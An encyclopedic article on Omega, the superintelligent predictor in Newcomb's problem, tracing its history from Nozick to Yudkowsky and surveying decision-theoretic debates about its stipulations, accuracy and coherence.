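# Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem and related thought experiments

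## From Nozick's unnamed being to Omega

Omega is an imaginary superintelligence in thought experiments about rational choice. It predicts what a person will do, arranges rewards according to the prediction, and then lets the person choose. It is usually the predictor in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes of money. The problem is one of the most disputed cases in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims ought to act. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 without naming the predictor.

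### The problem and the two arguments

In the version most people now tell, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). Before you arrived, a predictor with an excellent record forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both. You know these rules, and the predictor has already finished its work. The game can end in four ways:

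| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. If you take both boxes, the predictor very probably predicted that and you get $1,000, whereas if you take only the opaque box, it very probably predicted that and you get $1,000,000. Decision theorists make this exact by computing each act's expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability given that you do the act. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, calculate this for a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, counting a dollar as a unit of value. One-boxing comes to 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. Two-boxing comes to 0.1 × $1,001,000 plus 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000.

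One-boxing has the higher expected payoff even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever choice you make, the expected payoff is 1,000,000*p* dollars for one-boxing and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p* dollars for two-boxing, so one-boxing is better by this measure whenever *p* is above 0.5005.

According to MathWorld's *Newcomb's Paradox*, taking one box has the higher expected payoff only if the probability of finding the million when you take one box exceeds the probability when you take both by more than 0.001, the ratio of the two prizes. A predictor can have a good overall record without meeting this condition. Suppose a predictor always puts the million in the box, and nine people in ten take one box. The predictor is right 90 percent of the time, but you should take both boxes because the million is there either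 way.

The argument for taking both boxes is that the million is either already in the box or it isn't, and taking the second box won't change that. In either column of the table, two-boxing pays exactly $1,000 more. Decision theorists say that one act *dominates* another when it does better whatever the state of the world, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing here.

Each argument looks conclusive on its own, and both use the same four payoffs. Schmidtz and Wright point out that they differ in how they divide up the possible states of the world. If the columns are relabeled "predictor is right" and "predictor is wrong", the dominance disappears. One-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither choice is better in both columns. Resolving the conflict therefore requires deciding which way of drawing the table is legitimate.

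A natural rule would allow dominance reasoning only where the probabilities of the states do not vary with the act. That rule favours one-boxing, since the box is much more likely to be full if you one-box. Nozick formulated the rule and then rejected it, using a case about heredity. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene responsible also gives its carriers a scholarly bent. The man would somewhat rather be an academic than a professional baseball player. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because choosing scholarship would be a sign that he carries the gene. His choice of career is evidence about who his father was but cannot change that. On Nozick's view, setting dominance aside is justified only if the act *influences* the state, and mere correlation is not enough.

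By that test the million is like the father, and Nozick concluded, with some unease, that one should take both boxes. He granted that Newcomb's case is less clear than the one about the gene, and held that anyone who appeals to a parallel case must also explain why the original feels harder. But he judged Newcomb's case "still subject to dominance principles".

The dispute now centres on three theories of rational choice, which are easiest to tell apart by which boxes each recommends taking.

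- **Causal decision theory (CDT)** tells you to choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. You hold the world fixed up to the moment of acting, vary only the act, and see what follows. The contents of the box stay put, so you two-box.
- **Evidential decision theory (EDT)** tells you to choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had done. Learning that you had taken only the opaque box would be splendid news about what is in it, so you one-box.
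- **Logical decision theory (LDT)** is a family of newer views on which you choose as if fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever anything computes it. A good predictor has in effect worked out that same output in advance. You one-box, because the output settles both the forecast and the act.

These summaries follow Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an explanatory article written from a standpoint friendly to LDT. According to the article, philosophers first developed CDT to justify two-boxing on this problem.

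### The being of 1969 and the graduate student of 1974

Newcomb worked at the Livermore laboratory in California. According to *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* (2026), a French book chapter, he came upon the problem while thinking about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Martin Kruskal, a Princeton physicist and friend of both men, told Nozick about the problem in 1963, at a party according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick gave Newcomb full credit in print and said he wished the problem were his own. He and Newcomb disagreed about the answer. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2009) reports that Newcomb would have taken one box; Benford had worked with Newcomb and often discussed the problem with him.

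In his paper, Nozick calls the predictor only "a being" and says more about why you would trust it than about what it is. You have "enormous confidence" in its power to predict you. It has often predicted your choices correctly and never, so far as you know, incorrectly. It has also predicted the choices of other people facing these same boxes, many of them similar to you. You therefore believe that its prediction about you is almost certainly right. Nozick adds that one *might* tell a science-fiction story about a friendly visitor from another planet with advanced technology, but any being that produced the same confidence would serve. He goes no further than "almost certainly", so the set-up does not require a predictor that cannot err.

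Later versions of the problem tend to omit two details of Nozick's 1969 version. Both boxes were opaque, which Schmidtz and Wright note, though they make one transparent for ease of exposition. The being also left the million out of the box if it predicted that you would let a coin or some other chance event decide for you.

Five years later, Nozick suggested who the being might be. Martin Gardner had presented the problem in his mathematical games column in *Scientific American* in July 1973, and readers sent in some 650 pages of letters. Gardner passed them to Nozick, whose response filled the March 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Nozick invites readers to imagine the being as a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of terrestrial psychology and who measures the state of people's brains before predicting. He adds in brackets that they may instead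 imagine that it is God.

The student is the more useful suggestion because it supplies a mechanism. The student measured the state of your brain, and that state led both to the forecast and, later, to your choice. Nothing travels backwards in time, and the correlation between your choice and what is in the box is no stranger than the one between a scholarly bent and a disease. When the predictor is God, people start arguing about other things. Isaac Asimov wrote in a letter that he would take both boxes without hesitation, as "a snap of the finger in the face of the Almighty" and a vote for free will, and that he would willingly give up a million dollars for the gesture. This changes the question, because somebody who values defiance above a million dollars has different payoffs from the ones in the table.

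Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Most of the others called the problem impossible or inconsistent. Another reader, the physicist Mohan Kalelkar, questioned whether the second box must be definitely full or definitely empty before anyone opens it, by analogy with an electron in a quantum experiment. Nozick replied by imagining that the box has a transparent back and that someone has been looking into it for a week. This observer knows whether the money is there, and the decision seems to be the same as before.

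Readers of a popular magazine preferred one box, but they were a self-selected group, and philosophers as a whole do not share their preference. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 39.0 percent chose two boxes and 31.2 percent chose one.

### Where the name came from

The earliest known use of "Omega" for this character is in a message that Eliezer Yudkowsky sent on 9 December 1996 to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for enthusiasts of radical technological progress. Yudkowsky later became known for writing on rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence. In *A New Paradox*, Yudkowsky (1996) has Omega arrive on Earth, put you in a room with the two boxes, explain the rules in person and leave for its home galaxy. He writes that you can make Omega as accurate as you like. For example, it may have run the experiment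 on a hundred people and been right about every one. He also puts the dominance argument in everyday terms, saying that a friend who peeked inside the boxes would want you to take both, whatever the friend saw.

Yudkowsky's wording suggests that he was not the first to use the name. He introduces Omega as "customarily spoken of as" a superbeing from another planet, and says that some subscribers may have heard the paradox before. He seems to have been retelling a version already in circulation, and changing the superbeing into a superintelligence to suit his audience. Gardner's *aha! Gotcha*, a popular collection of paradoxes that includes Newcomb's, is an obvious place to look for an older Omega. Until somebody settles the matter, the 1996 message is better treated as an early use of the name than as its origin.

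The name "Omega" spread slowly. Bostrom (2001) calls the character "Predictor" in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, a short paper in the philosophy journal *Analysis*. Slate's 2002 article uses "a Being" and lets readers picture a genie, a supercomputer that scans minds, or God. In the philosopher James Joyce's book on causal decision theory, the predictor is a psychologist.

Yudkowsky's blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) popularized the name "Omega", at least on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of his blogging. The post opens with a superintelligence from another galaxy, "whom we shall call Omega", playing "a strange little game" with human beings. Omega has predicted correctly on each of a hundred observed occasions. It sets down the boxes and flies off before you choose. Yudkowsky reports that two-boxing is the dominant view among decision theorists, then attacks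 it by arguing that rational agents ought to end up with the money. This dispute is known by the taunt "why ain'cha rich?". The post became a standard text on LessWrong, and people there went on to use Omega in new dilemmas that don't involve boxes.

The wiki that LessWrong shares with its sister site, the Alignment Forum, has an entry on Omega. It defines Omega as a hypothetical superintelligent being, sometimes a perfect predictor and sometimes an almost perfect one, and likens it to Laplace's demon, an intellect imagined by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace that knows the position of every particle and every force at work and can calculate the entire future from them. Earlier versions of the entry also said that Omega perfectly implemented Bayesian rationality, the ideal of revising one's beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and compared its more powerful incarnations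 to the God of traditional theism without any particular moral qualities. Editors had cut both descriptions by the September 2020 version, which GreaterWrong's *Omega* reproduces, but kept the comparison to the demon. That comparison is misleading for Newcomb's problem, which requires the predictor to forecast only one choice between two options and, on the expected-utility argument, works with a predictor who is right 51 percent of the time.

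Other writers have treated the character less seriously. Arbital describes Omega as an "alien philosopher-troll" with a long list of known habits. *Newcomb's Paradox*, on the mathematics-learning website Brilliant, describes it as a robot that lives in space and rockets down to set people difficult problems for its own amusement.

By this stage, the name Omega had begun to appear in accounts of the original problem. Arbital's entry on Newcomb's problem gives what it calls "the original formulation", which begins with an alien named Omega who has come to Earth. Nozick's text doesn't use the name. The entry also has a transparent box where Nozick had an opaque one, and a run of 67 experiments without an error where Nozick had only a being that had never, so far as you knew, been wrong. It includes the rule about coin-flippers, which it credits to Newcomb, but suggests replacing it with the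 supposition that Omega can predict the coin as well. Nozick's being had to predict only that you would flip a coin, not how it would land.

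## What is stipulated about Omega, and why

Nozick asked his readers for little more than confidence in the predictor. Later writers have added many more conditions, mostly to stop people from solving an easier problem instead of the one about the boxes. The fullest list, on Arbital, is partly a joke. Its Omega funds itself by selling electricity and cares about human life only as experimental material, but most of the entries rule out a way of avoiding the dilemma.

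### The clauses and the escapes they close

Several clauses rule out ways around the dilemma that involve money. Omega adds a dollar's worth of pollution-free electricity to the world economy for every dollar it pays out, which removes the worry that the million came at other people's expense. The transparent box bursts into flames if you leave it, to stop you from leaving the $1,000 for a friend to collect later. Omega also judges emotions well enough to scale the prizes to suit you, making one improvement exactly a hundred times as welcome as another, so a reader who happens to need exactly $1,000 by Friday still faces the dilemma.

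Omega's notes to its subjects have always been truthful and, so far as anyone knows, have never left out anything important. Without that guarantee, subjects would have little reason to believe the payoffs Omega describes.

Omega deals with each person only once. Otherwise, even a convinced two-boxer might take one box now so that Omega would predict one-boxing next time. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. One of them extends this stipulation by requiring that you also have no wish to influence what other players receive and no interest in the predictor's own wealth.

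Omega leaves before anyone knows the result, and automatic machinery does the rest, so there is nobody to please or bargain with. Some of the readers who wrote to Gardner still looked for a third option. One imagined a numerologist who scans the boxes and never opens an empty one, and another proposed selling the unopened contents to a bystander for $10,000. Nozick asked what would prevent the predictor from taking the scanner into account.

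Other readers said that their choice would depend on when the being made its prediction. If it was still watching while they thought the problem over, they would try to settle on one box, and some hoped to switch at the last minute. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor. Neal removes the uncertainty about timing by having the predictor fill the boxes before you enter a room where you have ample time, with pencil and paper, to think. If you thought the problem over before the prediction, your thinking could influence it in the ordinary causal way, and CDT and EDT might no longer disagree.

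Ruling out time travel similarly ensures that the two theories recommend different choices. If your choice could affect whether the box had been filled, CDT would also recommend taking one box. After conversations with the philosopher Huw Price, a writer in the New Statesman (2025) came to think that quantum mechanics may allow such backward influence, in which case "the paradox dissolves". Newcomb devised a variation to challenge this solution. The predictor writes down a term for some whole number, and you get the million only if the number is prime, which your choice surely can't affect. Nozick replied that a believer in backward causation need not think your choice makes a number prime, since it would affect which number the predictor wrote down.

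Finally, Omega does not control people's minds. A hypnotist could have a perfect record of predictions by making people do whatever the hypnotist had written down, but those people would have no decision to make.

### Whether you might be the copy

A further stipulation is that Omega builds extremely detailed models of people but always makes sure that the models have no experiences of their own. If you find yourself looking at two boxes, you can therefore be certain that you are the real person.

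The clause blocks an argument for one-boxing that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. Your choice between the boxes could depend on anything in your head. In his example, you remember a counsellor called Andrew at Camp Kirkville who scolded you about a candy bar, count 27 letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", and take one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that can foresee that could foresee anything else about you, so Aaronson concludes that it must be running a simulation detailed enough to count as another you. The simulated you has the same thoughts and gets the same result from pinching itself, so you can't tell which of the two you are. If you are the simulation, your choice determines whether the million goes into the box. Aaronson repeats the argument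 in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where he stresses that this influence is of "an ordinary, causal" kind.

On these assumptions CDT can recommend one box. According to *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing if you are in the simulation, and $1,000 less if you are not. If *q* is your probability of being in the simulation, one-boxing is better when 1,000,000*q* > 1,000(1 − *q*), which holds for any *q* above 1/1,001. At even odds the advantage is $499,500, the figure Neal reaches. Since a one-in-a-thousand probability of being in the simulation is enough to reverse CDT's advice, the clause about experience has to exclude the possibility completely.

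The calculation assumes that a simulation would care how much money the real person gets. Aaronson takes this for granted. Neal argues that it would be bizarre for a being with your thoughts, unsure whether it is you, to be indifferent to your fortunes. A simulation that did not care would have nothing at stake in its choice. You would then decide as if you were the real person, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes.

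Readers of Aaronson's post doubted that a predictor needs a copy of you. One pointed out that it has to forecast only which box you take, which might depend on a small part of your brain. Aaronson answered that you could make the choice depend on any memory you liked. Another reader objected that people have limited powers of computation and can't base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. Aaronson then made the more modest claim that the predictor must be able to foresee your choice and anything that choice might depend on. The first reader also suggested that if Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor could check whether you had heard of it and accepted it. Most people's choices probably depend on much less than Aaronson supposes, so forecasting them well need not involve a copy.

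If a predictor does need a very detailed model, it is hard to say whether Arbital's clause could be true. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. On that view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of you would be conscious, and Omega could not prevent it. If functionalism is wrong and such a simulation could lack experience, you know you are not one, and Neal would treat the simulation's forecast like any other statistical prediction.

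### How accurate Omega has to be

The runs of 100 correct predictions in Yudkowsky's post and 67 on Arbital do not show that Omega cannot err. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time would get through 67 trials without a mistake about half the time, and 100 trials about 37 percent of the time. Lucky guessing is a very unlikely explanation, though, because someone tossing a fair coin would call 67 choices in a row correctly about once in 150 billion billion attempts.

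A good record means little unless it includes both players who took one box and players who took both, as with the predictor who always fills the box. In Yudkowsky's 1996 message, fifty people take one box and get the million, and fifty take both and get a thousand. Richard Brodie (1996) quoted this passage two days later in *RE*.

EDT recommends one-boxing even when Omega is far less accurate than this. With the usual prizes, any accuracy above 0.5005 is enough. For a large prize *M* and a small prize *K*, the threshold is 1/2 + *K*/(2*M*). Some writers make the large prize only ten times the small one, which raises the threshold to 0.55.

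Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out the 0.5005 threshold and saw no problem left to solve. Nozick pointed out that they had assumed each extra dollar to be worth as much as the last. Suppose that $1,000 is worth half as much to you as $1,000,000, and that adding $1,000 to the million is worth nothing. Taking only the opaque box then has the higher expected utility only if the predictor is right more than two times in three.

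Nozick also presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were only 60 percent accurate. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would choose, and notes that philosophers often set the accuracy at 90 percent and still find that people disagree.

Omega's method matters as well as its accuracy. A participant in a 2012 LessWrong thread, *Is Omega Impossible?*, imagined an Omega that asks people what they will do and believes them. It might well do better than chance, since some people are honest. But if you know its method, your best strategy is to promise to take one box and then take both, because Omega fills the box based on what you say, and your later choice is no further evidence about its contents.

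Neal turns this into a condition: nothing you know may change your probability that the prediction is right, given the choice you make. He applies it to a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, philosophers who favour one-boxing. They tell the story to make fun of two-boxers. In it, an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 percent of the time, makes a prediction about a contestant knowing only that she is a graduate student in philosophy. The student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal answers that she did nothing wrong. She knew that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she could work out beforehand that the opaque box was empty and that she would gain nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

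High accuracy makes Neal's condition easier to believe. If a predictor is wrong about one person in ten, you may suspect that you are one of the exceptions, but that is harder to believe if it is wrong about only one in ten thousand.

### Coins and other random devices

A player can try to defeat Omega by tossing a coin. If the rules don't cover this, the problem can stop working as intended even with a predictor that is usually right. In an example of Neal's, half the players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart and predicts each group's more likely choice is right 80 percent of the time. But a player who has settled on 0.8 knows that the predictor expects one box and that the million is there. If the player's random device then selects both boxes, the player collects $1,001,000.

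Newcomb's rule leaves the box empty for players who decide by flipping a coin. This makes the prize depend on how you reach your decision as well as on what you do, so Arbital prefers to have Omega predict the coin. Neal also sees no good reason for the rule, and compares it to withholding the million from anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

In Aaronson's solution, if you will take one box with probability *p*, the predictor puts in the million with the same probability *p*, so it does not have to foresee how the coin lands. Your expected payoff is then 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars, which is highest when *p* is 1, meaning you always take one box. CDT still recommends two boxes, so the dilemma remains, even though the predictor is right only half the time against a player who tosses a fair coin.

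Randomizing can very slightly raise your expected payoff against a predictor who relies on several simulations. Neal considers one that runs three and follows the majority. If you and your simulations each take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, your expected payoff is $1,000,000.08. A single simulation that takes both boxes rarely changes the majority, while the real you sometimes gets the extra $1,000.

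### Tricksters and rival predictors

Brodie was surprised that people were "so quick to believe" in such a predictor when research on psychic powers had found no evidence of anything similar. He argued that, having assumed something incredible, they should not be surprised if the conclusion conflicts with their ideas about causes.

*Is Omega Impossible?* developed this into a rival explanation, that Omega is a con man. The magicians Siegfried and Roy repeatedly made tigers appear in empty cages, and nobody concluded that tigers can teleport. By the same reasoning, 100 correct predictions out of 100 are "pathetic" evidence that Omega is not cheating. Probability theory supports this argument. A cheat who secretly fills the box after you choose will always have a perfect record, whereas an honest predictor with 99 percent accuracy gets 100 out of 100 right only about 37 percent of the time.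 A perfect record therefore favours cheating, which was already the more likely explanation. One participant in the thread posted a playable game in which Omega is never wrong, and another pointed out that the program filled the box after the player had chosen.

The suspicion makes the decision easy. The thread's author would take one box and let the con man complete the trick. Taking one box is also the right choice under CDT, because in this scenario your choice causes the box to be full.

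Another objection is that a different being might reward the opposite choice. Critics have called this being No-mega, and it puts in the million only if it expects you to take both boxes. The possibility matters if you are deciding in advance what sort of person to be, as John Q (2016) suggests in *Solving Newcomb’s problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory*. He says he would cultivate a disposition to take one box if the chance of a predictor like Omega were as high as one in ten. But if No-mega is just as likely as Omega, a habitual two-boxer does better by $1,000 on average. The one-boxer does better only if Omega accounts for more than 50.05 percent of the combined probability of the two. This matches the earlier accuracy threshold because No-mega pays exactly what an Omega that was always wrong would pay.

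Once you have watched fifty one-boxers leave with a million dollars each, you know you are dealing with Omega and not No-mega. No-mega is still a problem only when you must commit before either being has appeared, or when, as in counterfactual mugging, you must pay for a reward you would have received if a coin had landed differently.

The usual reply to both objections is that "Omega" is shorthand for a problem with no complications beyond those stated, like a physics exercise with a frictionless pulley. A participant in the 2012 thread described Omega problems as "idealised test problems" for finding the strengths and weaknesses of formal decision theories. We can ask what CDT would recommend in such a problem without expecting to face it.

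That is a good answer to anyone who rejects the problem merely because Omega is improbable. It doesn't explain how a rational person could come to believe the stipulations, which matters because EDT's advice depends on the chooser's beliefs. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has challenged those who rely on Newcomb's problem. He asks them to describe a case in full, including how the decision-maker could rationally arrive at the required probabilities.

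People can be convinced fairly easily that a predictor exists when little is at stake. Neal discusses a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program developed at MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and that it had been right about 92 percent of one-boxers and 83 percent of two-boxers. The program did not exist, but the stakes were around a dollar, so the participants had little reason to question what they were told. Sixty-five percent of them took one box.

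To meet Bermúdez's challenge, Neal describes a predictor that sorts people by traits such as height, education and brain volume, and knows how often each group takes one box. Suppose that four-fifths of the population belong to a group in which 5 percent take one box, and the rest to a group in which 55 percent do. The predictor can be right 77 percent of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. To learn how people choose when the money is real, it must first run sham sessions, perhaps with bribed witnesses who vouch for its record. If its forecasts turn out worse than it claimed, it lowers the claim and tries again until the claim matches its results. Later players can rely on a genuine record, provided they don't know both which group they are in and what the predictor forecasts for that group.

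This makes a moderately accurate predictor believable without superintelligence, but Neal thinks a predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts in detail to be around 99.99 percent accurate. If he is also right that such a simulation would be conscious, the better Omega's record is, the less reason you have to believe that its models of players are not conscious.

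## Whether a perfect predictor is a coherent idea

Among the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* to try to resolve the problem, some refused to choose between the boxes. Thirteen called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that the predictor cannot exist because supposing that it does leads to a contradiction. Some philosophers agree with these seventeen. Mackie, in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977), concluded that the situation, as its inventors intended it, "simply cannot occur".

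Two changes to the problem are common responses to such objections. One lets Omega make an occasional mistake. The other, which Alignment Forum's *Perfect Predictor* describes, replaces the human player with a computer program whose code Omega can read. Omega can then predict the program's choice by running a copy, though a hardware fault or a hacker could still make the prediction wrong. Neal agrees that this would work if the program deliberates in an artificial environment with no outside input, but he warns that it is a different problem, because the right choice for a program may not be the right choice for a person.

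### Physics and free will

One reader, the University of Texas physicist George Fredericks, objected that the being would need a way of collecting information faster than light. Your choice might depend on anything you see while you deliberate, so the being would have to foresee every light signal that will reach your eyes. Suppose you think for ten minutes, and a flare erupts on the Sun just as the being fills the boxes. The light takes about eight minutes to arrive, so nobody on Earth could have known about the flare when the being made its prediction.

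Nozick reported this objection without answering it, and later work supports it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that nothing inside a universe, even a deterministic one, could be certain of predicting it. The laws fix a future event only given everything that could affect it. Under special relativity, that always includes events whose light has not yet reached the predictor. In Newton's physics, a predictor can collect facts forever without learning that it has them all, and one more object somewhere could change the result. Neal adds that the "no cloning" theorem of quantum mechanics rules out copying a person's exact physical state without disturbing it.

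These arguments count against a predictor that cannot fail, but not against one that rarely does, since few people's choice of boxes would depend on a solar flare. Neal says that nobody yet knows whether human thought depends only on features of the brain coarse enough to measure. He suspects that a good simulation is possible in principle, but that it would often be wrong about some people, whose decisions might depend on whether a particular memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. The objection does not apply to a program in a sealed environment, because engineers design digital computers so that their states can be copied exactly.

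Other readers argued that if the being can predict your decision almost with certainty, you are not really choosing. Nozick thought this hard to establish, since the being appears to be predicting choices. He also denied that predictability and determinism imply each other. If causes could work backwards, an uncaused decision might produce an earlier prediction of itself. Laws might also determine every event but be impossible to use to calculate what will happen.

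Nozick also did not accept that a free act is simply an uncaused one, since nobody would be responsible for an act that had no cause. He suggested that causes can work through reasons. You believe there is a magazine in front of you partly because there is one, and this doesn't make the belief any less yours. Doing something because it was the better thing to do might be no more troubling. He admitted that this is less comforting when people act wrongly.

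Letting Omega make mistakes does little to answer the objection about free will. Anyone who thinks a foreseen choice isn't a real choice has to say how reliable the foresight must be, and a friend who can nearly always predict your order in a restaurant doesn't stop you from ordering it. A chess program is a more useful example. You can predict its next move perfectly by running a copy, but the program still arrives at the move by comparing it with others. Decision theory needs only this kind of comparison, since it is about which option the comparison should favour.

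*Contingent Free Choice* (2019) argues that the paradox disappears once we specify which kind of free choice we mean. "Independent" free choice, the stronger kind, leads to taking both boxes, while "contingent" free choice, which is compatible with being predicted, leads to taking one. But Nozick took both boxes without claiming to be unpredictable. He claimed only that his choice could not influence what was already in the box. Defining free choice therefore does not settle the disagreement.

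### Players who do the opposite

A player might try to prove Omega wrong. Ismael describes a simple machine that does this, a box with a red light and a green light. It takes a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. This "counterpredictive device" is deterministic, and anyone could write a short program that behaves the same way. Yet a predictor that has to reveal its forecast to the device will always be wrong, however much it knows and however fast it calculates.

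The reason is that the forecast is one of the causes of the flash. To work out what the device will do, the predictor must know what forecast the device will receive, which is the forecast it is still trying to make. A bystander who sees the forecast go in can easily predict the flash, and so can the original predictor if it doesn't give the device its forecast.

In Newcomb's problem, an opaque box hides the forecast, so a player who wants to defy Omega doesn't know which choice would do it. The player could get around this by calculating what Omega will predict and then doing the opposite, a version the philosopher Michael Scriven discussed in 1965. This works only if the player can finish the calculation in time, and a human can't out-calculate a superintelligence. If the player and Omega are programs of similar power, the problem has to specify that the player can't simulate Omega.

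If both boxes are transparent, you can see what Omega predicted before you choose. Suppose Omega puts a million dollars in the second box if and only if it predicts that you will take that box alone, and your policy is to take both boxes if you see the million and only the second box if you don't. If Omega predicts that you will take only the second box, it puts in the million, and you take both. If it predicts that you will take both, it leaves the second box empty, and you take only that one. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that requiring less accuracy doesn't help. Omega can't be right about you even 1 percent of the time, because either prediction would be false.

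One philosopher solves this by banning such policies. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to change what Omega predicts, so that it fills the box if and only if you would take that box alone *on seeing it full*. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses the same rule. The table compares the two rules for each possible policy.

| Your policy | Omega predicts what you will do | Omega predicts what you would do on seeing the million |
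|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | Only "one box" comes true | Box full, you get $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | Only "both boxes" comes true | Box empty, you get $1,000 |
| Take one box only if it is full | Either prediction comes true | Box full, you get $1,000,000 |
| Take one box only if it is empty | Neither prediction comes true | Box empty, you get $0 |

The original rule also doesn't determine whether the box is full under the third policy, because whatever Omega predicts about this player will come true. Omega's prediction therefore decides what the player does. The revised rule gives exactly one result for every policy. The defiant player in the last row gets nothing under it, because that player would take both boxes on seeing the million, and so finds the box empty and takes only that box.

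According to MacDermott and colleagues, the revision works because it removes a circular dependence. Under the first rule, the prediction depends on the decision, which depends on what the player sees, which depends on the prediction. Under the second, the prediction depends on the player's decision rule, which exists before anyone fills a box. If the player is a program, Omega runs it with "the box is full" as input and records the answer.

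### Predicting what never happens

Under the revised rule, Omega leaves the box empty if it predicts that you would take both boxes on seeing it full. You then never see it full, so nobody can check the prediction. If Omega cannot err, it is also unclear what the prediction is about.

The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to town only if you will pay $100 when you get there. The driver can tell whether you will. If the driver is a perfect predictor, someone who never pays never reaches town. Asking what this person would do in town means supposing that a perfect predictor made a mistake, which is a contradiction. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so you could "prove" both that the person would pay and that they wouldn't.

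In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Chris Leong notes that the difficulty disappears if the driver is slightly unreliable. In Leong's example, the driver draws a number from 1 to 10,000. If it is 1, the driver gives you a lift whether or not you would pay, and otherwise the driver predicts perfectly. If the driver draws 120, we can still easily imagine that the number had been 1 and the non-payer had reached town. Leong doesn't think it is enough to treat every perfect predictor as if it had such a small error rate, because people may reasonably want to act differently when they know the predictor cannot fail.

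Leong's own solution is to separate a situation from the information that represents it. A person who never pays can't be in town, so he considers it meaningless to ask what they would do there. But we can still ask how their decision procedure would respond to the observations that someone in town would have. We take those observations from a person who does pay and give them to the decision procedure of the person who doesn't. The procedure outputs "don't pay", so the driver leaves that person in the desert.

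A program can easily be given any input, true or false. The human equivalent would be a deception, such as driving the hitchhiker to a film set that looks exactly like the town. Leong later added that updateless decision theory already works in much the same way. In this theory, a member of the LDT family, the agent chooses a policy for all the inputs it might receive, and the policy includes responses to observations the agent could never make.

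If Omega is perfect, a player who sees the million in a transparent box can infer that they will take only that box, since otherwise it would be empty. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong says that only one action is then consistent with the facts, so the question of what the player should do has a trivial answer. He recovers a real decision by setting aside the knowledge that the box is full. We can then compare a player who takes one box and finds a million with a player who takes both and finds only $1,000. Both possibilities are consistent, but comparing them evaluates the choice from the standpoint of someone who hasn't looked. Decision theories disagree about whether a player who has looked should reason this way.

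### Two games under one description

David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argue in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* that Newcomb's problem leaves out something essential. They say it describes two different games, and that each of the usual answers is correct for one of them.

Call your choice *y* and the prediction *g*. The probability of each combination of the two, P(*y*, *g*), can be split up in two ways:

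- P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*), the probability of the prediction given your choice, times the probability of your choice.
- P(*y* | *g*) × P(*g*), the probability of your choice given the prediction, times the probability of the prediction.

A player whom Wolpert and Benford call Fearful uses the first formula. The predictor controls P(*g* | *y*), which is its accuracy, and Fearful controls P(*y*), so Fearful does best to take one box. A player called Realist uses the second formula. The predictor controls P(*g*), and Realist chooses without knowing the prediction. Wolpert and Benford take this to mean that Realist can give *y* any probabilities, as long as they are the same for every *g*, so Realist does best to take both boxes.

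The two games can't both be going on. Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time about each choice, and you choose by tossing a coin that has no connection with the prediction. The predictor must then have predicted one box equally often whether you take one or two. But to be 90 percent accurate, it must have predicted one box 90 percent of the time when you take one and 10 percent of the time when you take two. The same conflict arises for any accuracy above one half, unless you are certain to make one particular choice. Wolpert and Benford therefore call perfect prediction a red herring, and making Omega fallible doesn't answer their objection.

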